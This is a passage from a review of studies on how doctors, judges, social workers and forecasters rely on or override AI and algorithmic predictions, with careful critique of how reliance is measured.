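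The model nevertheless seemed to improve the estimates themselves. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 points. This can happen even when more crossings are harmful than helpful, because a small change near 25% can make a right answer wrong, while a large improvement that doesn't cross 25% leaves the answer unchanged. Nobody estimated the images twice without the model, so practice may explain some of the improvement, and ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the crossings.

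*Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong if they saw the results of their own decisions. It analyzed 223 online participants who described themselves as doctors, 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second. Each saw 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

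The classifications had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

| | Labelled high | Labelled low | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
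| Second experiment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices would lead to recovery for about 65% of patients with the high label and 48% of those with the low label. The physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability did not predict how closely they followed its labels.

The physicians had limited evidence against the AI. Someone who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. Because the disease was invented, the physicians also had no medical knowledge to check the labels against. The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two effectiveness ratings, but the experiments had no group that saw patients without labels, so physicians might have overrated a useless drug even without the AI.

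### Agreeing with a model more often than it is right

A high rate of agreement does not always mean excessive trust. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 dermatology doctors and trainees to judge ten images of skin lesions each. The model first predicted features that a dermatologist would recognise, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then used them to predict whether the lesion was malignant. The model was right on 70% of the images, but participants agreed with it 81% of the time.

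Experts agree with a model more often than it is right if they share its errors in more cases than they reject its correct answers. This can happen before they see any predictions, if the same images mislead both the experts and the model. The participants were right 78% of the time. On yes/no questions, two parties who are right 78% and 70% of the time could agree on anywhere from 48% to 92% of cases without influencing each other. Recording the participants' judgements before they saw the predictions would have shown where in this range they started.

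All the participants could use sliders to correct the model's features and watch its diagnosis update. Seven did so, on about 32 of the 120 readings. Agreement with the model's original diagnosis was 66% on those readings and 82% on the rest. Furby and colleagues suggest that making corrections helped participants calibrate their trust, because 66% is close to the model's accuracy. But participants chose when to make corrections, and they were probably more likely to do so when they already disagreed with the model. Accuracy was about the same for participants who made corrections (79%) and those who did not (78%).

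The corrections also affect the headline figure, because it counts a match with any diagnosis the model gave, even one it gave only after the participant had changed its features. Agreement with the original diagnoses was 77.5%. In a second experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice. Agreement was higher when players made corrections (87% against 77%), so being able to correct a model does not reliably make people more sceptical of it.

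### Advice from language models

Early evidence suggested that physicians gained little from language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work either with access to GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises these results.

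Physicians did better in a later trial with the same cases and scoring method. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on where they differed. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources, then 82% after revising their answers with the model. That rise may include the benefit of a second look, but the 85% comes from a separate randomised group.

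Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the way physicians worked with the model, because the model alone performed about as well in both trials. This is plausible, but the two trials had different physicians, and those in the later one may have had more practice with chatbots. Among physicians who answered before seeing the model's advice, the advice raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12 (8% of cases).

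The trial also showed that a model and an expert can agree because the model follows the expert. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model did. When the physician went first, the model received the physician's answer before producing its analysis, which was meant to be independent. A researcher who measured only final agreement could easily have concluded that the physicians were relying on the model.

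Other trials have deliberately included wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for one group and left the other group's recommendations free of errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

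The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Training did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice. But as in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. Physicians who ignored the planted errors would still have been at a disadvantage, because the other group had correct advice on all six cases.

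The form of the advice may affect how often professionals accept wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three forms.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses they matched |
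|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The high rate of matching in the second row is surprising, because seeing alternatives should remind readers that the first diagnosis could be wrong. In three of the seven cases where it was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list.

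However, GPT-4 gave different answers in the three forms, so it made mistakes on different cases. The list may have put first wrong diagnoses that radiologists would have found plausible anyway. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every form or wrong in every form, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. But this restriction also removed the cases where the form of the advice could matter most, so the result does not rule out a real effect.

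GPT-4 and GPT-4o are much weaker than current models, so the accuracy figures in these trials are out of date. Physicians' responses to a model's wrong diagnosis may have changed less, since a better model's mistakes can be just as hard to recognise.

### Ignoring useful predictions

Logg, Minson and Moore's 2019 experiment is a standard example of professionals relying too little on algorithms. But the national security professionals who took part also gave little weight to advice from other people, so they may have been sceptical of advice in general.

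Newer research on "experts" does not always study professionals. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites the forecasting experiment as evidence that experts rely too little on AI, then tests a possible remedy on people making personal finance decisions. Its "experts" are participants who rated their own financial knowledge highly, and the paper states that the term does not imply a credential. The AI advised some participants on every decision and withheld advice from others on a random selection of decisions. Withholding some advice made "experts" more willing to accept the rest and tended to make "non-experts" less willing. A self-rating measures confidence at least as much as skill, so financial advisers might respond differently.

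Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, provide stronger evidence that professionals are sceptical of AI. They surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians, from more than a fifth of the country's clinics, about fictitious patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. Half of them saw a result from an AI tool that used the patient's records, and the rest saw one from a dipstick, a quick urine test that they use routinely.

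The physicians learned that both the dipstick and the AI would give a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones. A positive result from either should double the odds of infection (0.80/0.40), and a negative one should divide them by three (0.20/0.60). Yet on average physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 10.9 points, or 41% less, after an AI result.

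Huang and colleagues also fitted a version of the updating equation from the previous section, with separate weights for positive and negative results. The table applies these weights to a physician's initial estimate of 50%.

| Result | Bayes' rule | After the dipstick | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians adjusted their judgments almost perfectly in response to dipstick results. With the AI, they adjusted them by about the same amount after a positive or a negative result, although a negative result is stronger evidence. This also affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

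The average also combines two groups of physicians. About 34% of those given the AI result changed their estimate by less than three points for most patients, compared with 7% of those given the dipstick result. The rest of the AI group responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but still underused negative AI results. Huang and colleagues think this is because medical students learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but aren't taught an equivalent rule for the AI.

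The experiment compares a new AI tool with a familiar dipstick test, so it cannot separate distrust of AI from distrust of anything new. Physicians might have been just as wary of a new chemical test. A careful physician might also revise their judgment less after the AI result because the tool used the patient's medical history, part of which the physician had already taken into account, while the dipstick added entirely new information.

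The second part of the survey makes this unlikely to be the main explanation, because it suggests that these physicians did not account for overlapping evidence. They saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, which makes the dipstick largely redundant, and others learned that it had not. Under Bayes' rule, the first group should have changed their estimates by 7.3 points less than the second. The actual difference was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study also appeared to count shared evidence twice.

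### Experience

Several experiments suggest that experience protects professionals from bad advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers got more than twice as many scans right as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports on 20 radiology residents who assessed breast cancer risk. The odds of bias from the AI's estimates were 0.09 times as high for residents at the more advanced level of training. If half of the junior residents' decisions showed this bias, about 8% of the senior residents' would. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller.

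Other experiments have found no clear effect of experience. Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 140 radiologists in the chest X-ray study and found that neither years of experience, chest specialisation nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted whose accuracy would improve with the model. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared more and less senior physicians among 42 orthopaedic specialists. The difference in their gains from a language model was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

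| Study | What it measured | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | Higher with more experience |
| Radiology residents | Bias from the AI's risk estimates | Lower with more training |
| Tumour cells | Movement towards the prediction | Lower with more experience |
| Chest X-rays | Change in accuracy with the model | No reliable effect |
| Orthopaedics | Gain from the model | Not significant |
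| Everett and colleagues | Score with the model | Not significant |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether physicians used the AI | No relationship with age |

The first three studies measured how easily the model swayed people. The next three measured how well people performed with the model, which also depends on how often they accept correct advice. Suppose a junior and a senior expert each have the same 29 disagreements with the model as in the invented example. The junior switches to the model's answer in 10 of the 17 cases where it is right and 6 of the 12 where it is wrong. The senior switches in 6 of the cases where it is right and 2 where it is wrong. Both have a net gain of four correct answers, although the senior resists 83% of the wrong predictions and the junior 50%. Experience can therefore make professionals harder to mislead without increasing how much a model improves their accuracy.

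Part of the apparent effect may come from how researchers measure reliance. To avoid the problems of weight of advice, Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance between an expert's two estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the second estimate to the prediction. This score always lies between 0 and 1, and it fell by 0.06 for each of three steps in experience, from under five years to over 15. But an expert who moves away from the prediction also gets a positive score. For example, an expert who first says 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and then says 20% scores 20/(20 + 40) = 0.33.

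Experts who give different answers two weeks apart for no particular reason appear to rely on the model. If less experienced pathologists are also less consistent, they will appear to rely on it more, even if the model influences everyone equally.

Experience may also matter less than where a professional works. The Danish physicians who used the AI result were more likely to work in clinics with many video and email consultations. Their prescribing habits, the quality of their prescribing and their familiarity with generative AI made no clear difference. When asked what had influenced them, physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to mention distrust or a lack of transparency, while those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on.

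### Confidence and time pressure

People who are sure of their own answer usually change it less after seeing the AI's. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, students adopted the AI's answer more than twice as often when their confidence was lowest as when it was highest. The effect among pathologists was much weaker, with reliance falling by only 0.03 for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale (p = 0.05). But the two studies measured different things. The students had just stated their confidence and disagreed with the AI, whereas the pathologists had stated theirs two weeks earlier, and the analysis included images where they and the model nearly agreed from the start.

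Pathologists who were more confident after seeing the prediction had relied on it more, by 0.08 for each point of confidence. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence may increase reliance, but adopting the model's estimate could easily be what made the pathologists surer, because two sources then agreed. The confidence that experts report after seeing a prediction is therefore of little use for predicting whether they will follow it.

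Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving participants only ten seconds for half of the images. The measure of reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). People in a hurry are probably also less consistent, which would raise this measure even if the prediction had no extra influence. Participants abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown.

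Those 19 mistakes seemed larger under time pressure, with an average error of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. The published spread of the errors implies a standard error of about 6 points for this difference, so it could be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting earlier research, with people relying more on automation when time was short in one study and less in another. A countdown may also differ from the pressure of a busy clinic, where there is a long list of cases but the pathologist can still spend longer on a difficult one.

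### Difficulty and the model's certainty

Professionals have more to gain from advice on difficult questions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% for those who saw a Black female patient. Many of the gains came from the first question, where only 12% initially realised that the patient needed full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department.

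This doesn't establish that physicians follow advice more readily when a question is hard. If 88% of them answer a hard question wrong at first, 88% can improve by switching, but almost nobody can improve on an easy one. Researchers would have to compare the switch fractions across questions to separate willingness to switch from the opportunity to do so. The trial also used a single patient case and did not control for the benefit of thinking again.

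Professionals seem to respond to information about how reliable the model is. In the second part of the Danish survey, some physicians saw an AI tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%, while others saw one with 80% and 60%. The first group raised their estimates more after positive results. After negative results, both groups lowered their estimates by about the same amount, even though a negative result should divide the odds of infection by seven with the better tool and by only three with the other.

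Physicians can use a model's overall accuracy to judge how much to trust it in general, but not to identify which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 physicians trained in the use of AI assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

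The case-by-case ratings probably helped most, since only they could identify the three wrong recommendations, but the trial tested the two kinds of information together. The trial's result fits that of the endoscopists, who adopted the AI's diagnosis far more often when its confidence seemed high. A rating helps physicians only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

### Why the results conflict

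Some of the conflicts come from dividing by different totals. The inexperienced mammography readers were wrong on 80% of the scans with wrong suggestions, while the pathologists' automation bias rate was 7% of all their assessments. The mammography readers' mistakes on the 12 scans with wrong suggestions amount to 24% of the last 40 scans, and they would have made some of these mistakes without any suggestion. The remaining gap is much smaller and could come from the ten correct suggestions at the start, the participants' lack of experience or the difference in task.

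Raised error rates explain other alarming figures. The physicians in Pakistan lost an average of 14 points when half of the recommendations were wrong. If the loss came entirely from the three cases with wrong advice, it was about 28 points per case. If physicians responded similarly to a model that was wrong in one case in ten, their average would be about 3 points lower than with error-free advice. This estimate is rough because physicians who rarely see mistakes may check less carefully.

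Neither explanation accounts for why a third of the Danish physicians largely ignored the AI while the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* followed meaningless labels through 60 patients. A more likely reason is that the two groups differed in what they knew. The Danish physicians were judging a common infection and had learned that the tool was only moderately accurate. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* faced an invented disease and had no information about the patients except the label. Professionals may follow a model mainly when they have little other information, which would also fit the finding that people who are confident in their own answer rely less on a model.

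That explanation does not account for an earlier study cited by Rosbach and colleagues. General practitioners in that study estimated cancer risk, another task they know from practice, and moved on average about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. An experiment could test the explanation directly by giving physicians the same predictions for the same patients and randomly varying how much other information they receive.

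## Measuring trust from records of ordinary work

Most workplaces store the model's prediction and the expert's final decision, but not what the expert thought before seeing the prediction. These records still have advantages over an experiment because they cover thousands of real cases, and the experts have often worked with the model for months. The usual statistic is the override rate, the share of predictions that the final decision contradicts.

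### What an override rate leaves open

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Much of this difference comes from how rarely they detained anyone, so it does not by itself show that they trusted the algorithm more when it was lenient. Overall, 83% of defendants went free before trial. A judge who ignored the algorithm and released a random 83% of defendants would override 17% of the recommendations to release and 83% of those to detain.

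Experts may also agree with a prediction when they would have made the same decision without it. In the hundred invented cases, the logged override rate would be 29% for an expert whom the model had not influenced at all.

An override can reflect information the model lacks. The bail judges saw a report that sometimes noted evidence of mental illness or a threat to a witness, and the algorithm did not use those notes. An expert may also accept the prediction but override it for another reason. A social worker can believe that a child is at high risk and still not send an investigator, because one visited last month. Some employers also make overriding harder than agreeing, for instance by requiring a supervisor's approval.

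Logs are more informative about sudden changes. In the bail data, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Defendants just above and just below that score should be similar, so the drop is good evidence that the recommendation influenced the judges, but not that it improved their decisions.

### Showing the score in a random half of cases

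An employer can recover the missing baseline by randomly choosing which cases show the prediction. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation that came with a pretrial risk score. The percentages below are new calculations from the paper's counts for 1,891 cases.

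| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail set when recommended | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond given when recommended | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail set, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge could see the score, the judge agreed with three quarters of the recommendations. Agreement would have been about 70% without the score, so showing it added only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a net reduction of about one fifth in disagreements. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, so the score mostly affected which defendants had to pay.

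It is harder to tell whether these changes were improvements, but randomisation gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases, and the judge gives 750 signature bonds in each. In the half without the score, 150 of the people released commit a new offence, compared with 140 in the half with it. With the score, the judge has therefore made 10 fewer wrong releases and 10 more right ones. Both halves should contain the same number of people who would not offend, so 10 more right releases also mean 10 fewer people who paid bail unnecessarily. The score has prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the total number of mistakes in either half remains unknown.

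Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge was wrong. Because a judge decided every case, they could only calculate a range for how often the recommendations alone would have been wrong. That range still showed that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

These were interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported on the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among people with the second-highest score for new criminal activity, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Among all defendants, 28% were involved in new criminal activity when the score was available and 27% when it was not. Griffin and colleagues suggest that crime didn't fall because the score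 separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly and because few people's behavior depended on the bail decision, about 5% of those arrested by their estimate. If so, the trial could measure reliance well, but even perfect reliance could hardly have reduced crime.

Randomising by case can make a score's influence look smaller than it is when the same person handles cases with and without the score. A judge who sees the score in half of the cases may learn to apply its logic in the others. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments when an algorithm's effect changes as people see more of its output.

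### Newer field experiments

Two newer trials used randomisation with much larger groups of professionals. In both, anyone reading only the log would have misjudged how the professionals used the scores.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues worked with a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in one admissions round (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had trained two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which one's score to display. This avoided deliberately showing anyone a worse score, which would have been unethical. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, typically about two points apart.

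Showing an applicant's higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). Applicants with higher displayed scores were still much more likely to be admitted, which would look like heavy reliance in a log, but the officers' decisions and the models' scores mostly agreed because both were based on the same applications.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because the university admitted so few people. Among applicants whose two scores differed, about 4% were admitted when officers saw the lower one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of showing the higher score instead runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the higher score could have increased an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. The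 trial also had no group without scores, so it did not test whether having a score at all changed decisions.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial covering 4,681 children and about 170 child-protection workers, who met in teams to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. Workers investigated high-scoring children no more often with the score than without it, so anyone measuring adherence would have concluded that they ignored it.

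But children whose cases came with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills found that the teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who did not, without investigating more children overall. Notes from the meetings suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, workers were freer to discuss recent changes. The teams may therefore have relied on the score to direct their attention rather than to decide the case.

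The estimated reduction in injuries, 0.034 admissions per child, is uncertain (standard error 0.019, p = 0.07), although a combined index of harm also fell. Children whose score was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to look it up did no better than the control group, which makes it more likely that the score itself caused the difference.

### Scores that were wrong by accident

It would be unethical to give social workers false scores deliberately to test whether they notice, but software faults sometimes do so by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied such a fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, workers deciding which calls to investigate saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated.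 Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores for the 11,802 calls in their data, from January 2015 to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases whose displayed scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. Workers could still see the original records, and they had learned to do the job before the score existed.

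These comparisons alone do not show that workers spotted the errors, because someone who ignored the score and read the records would also investigate more of the cases whose correct score was high. Separating the two explanations requires evidence that workers used the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory group. Workers investigated 58% of these cases before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

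But once workers had the tool, they investigated these high-risk cases about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference, it cannot explain the rise from 58% to 71%. The tool may have led workers to read the records more carefully in general, or something else may have changed in the same month.

Some of the correct scores differed from the displayed ones because information about the family, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, had changed after the call. These recalculated scores may include facts that nobody knew when the worker decided. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered much less than the zeros.

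### Judges who override at different rates

Researchers can still compare experts with each other when an employer has neither randomised the predictions nor shown wrong ones. Angelova and colleagues compared 62 bail judges. This works because the court assigned cases almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time, so the judges saw similar people.

A judge who releases 83% of defendants should be compared with an algorithm that releases the 83% it considers safest. Otherwise a strict judge would look skilled just for releasing fewer people. The comparison is based on misconduct, which means that a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. But the judge has detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, and no one knows how they would have behaved if released.

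Researchers can estimate the missing information by comparing judges with different release rates. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80%, of whom 12% commit misconduct, and another releases 90%, of whom 13% do. Extending a straight line through these two points gives a misconduct rate of 14% for a judge who releases everyone below that score, as the algorithm would. Angelova and colleagues drew such a line through the results of all 62 judges for each of many cut-off scores.

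They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the records, so an override rate cannot show which experts make useful overrides. The two groups seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

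This method relies heavily on the straight line. If it is replaced with only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge gave similar results to the main analysis. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to decide whose overrides to restrict. The method also assumes that judges have a single aim, which the law in this city requires. It would not suit the child-protection workers, who have to weigh several aims.

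In Dane County the judge did better than the recommendations, while in this city most judges did worse than the algorithm. Two differences between the studies help explain this. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%, so much of the algorithm's disadvantage came from being stricter, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before comparing judges with the algorithm. Their algorithm also predicted misconduct well, while the Dane County score predicted it poorly.

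### Adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasting avoids the selective labels problem, because a company usually learns what it sold whether or not anyone changed the forecast. Many companies log both the statistical forecast and the planner's adjusted version. The forecast value added is the error of the original forecast minus the error of the adjusted one. If the software predicts 100 units, the planner changes this to 130 and the company sells 110, the error grows from 10 to 20 and the value added is −10.

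In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly large ones. The paper found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and concluded that planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

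Downward adjustments can look more accurate than they are if the company records sales rather than demand. A shop that cuts its forecast from 100 to 60 and stocks only 60 units cannot sell more than 60, so the lower forecast will appear accurate even if 100 customers wanted the product. Forecasts that planners left unchanged are also hard to interpret from the log, because a planner may have checked the forecast and agreed with it, or never opened it.

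Overrides can also be judged by their effect on profit, which matters more to a company than forecast accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops that tested whether merchants should be able to override the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Allowing overrides raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. This is consistent with the pooled results, since a few adjustments to expensive products can earn more than many small mistakes cost. A company should therefore not abolish overrides just because half of them fail to improve accuracy.

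### Pressure to agree

An expert who rejects a correct prediction at work can be sued, whereas one in a laboratory study loses at most a small bonus. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed something serious on a scan. When an AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist dismissed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient, and 78.7% did in a case of missed lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also found nothing, and when they learned the AI's error rate.

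The research had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Its lead author, Michael Bernstein, warned there that missing an abnormality the AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. This gives radiologists a reason to accept a flag, or order another scan, even when they are fairly sure the flag is a false alarm. The pressure is probably only towards accepting flags, because both cases concerned missed disease. If it affects behaviour, hospital logs should show radiologists becoming more reluctant to reject the AI's flags than to add findings it missed.

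These studies measured the opinions of mock jurors, not the behaviour of doctors. They also concern lay jurors in the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts determine liability in other legal systems.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides more direct evidence that pressure changes what judges do. Just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Anyone measuring trust from a log of the months before an election would overestimate how much these judges trusted the algorithm.

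A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision.

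Radiologists could reduce the pressure on them by reading each scan alone before reading it with the AI's output. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's output, than if the radiologist had first read it alone. Storing both readings would also improve a hospital's records, because they would include the initial judgements that most workplaces lack.

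### When the baseline moves

A measurement of reliance can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect was gone within two months. By contrast, the radiologists in the blood-clot study described earlier rejected fewer of the AI's flags by the second year. A trial lasting a few weeks could miss either change.

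The expert's unaided skill may also change. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

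The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or have seen different patients. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something unrelated to skill had lowered detection in general.

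Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to its help. That would harm patients just as much, but a reminder might fix it, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A study could separate these explanations by following centres that introduce AI at randomly chosen times and comparing them with centres that don't have it yet.

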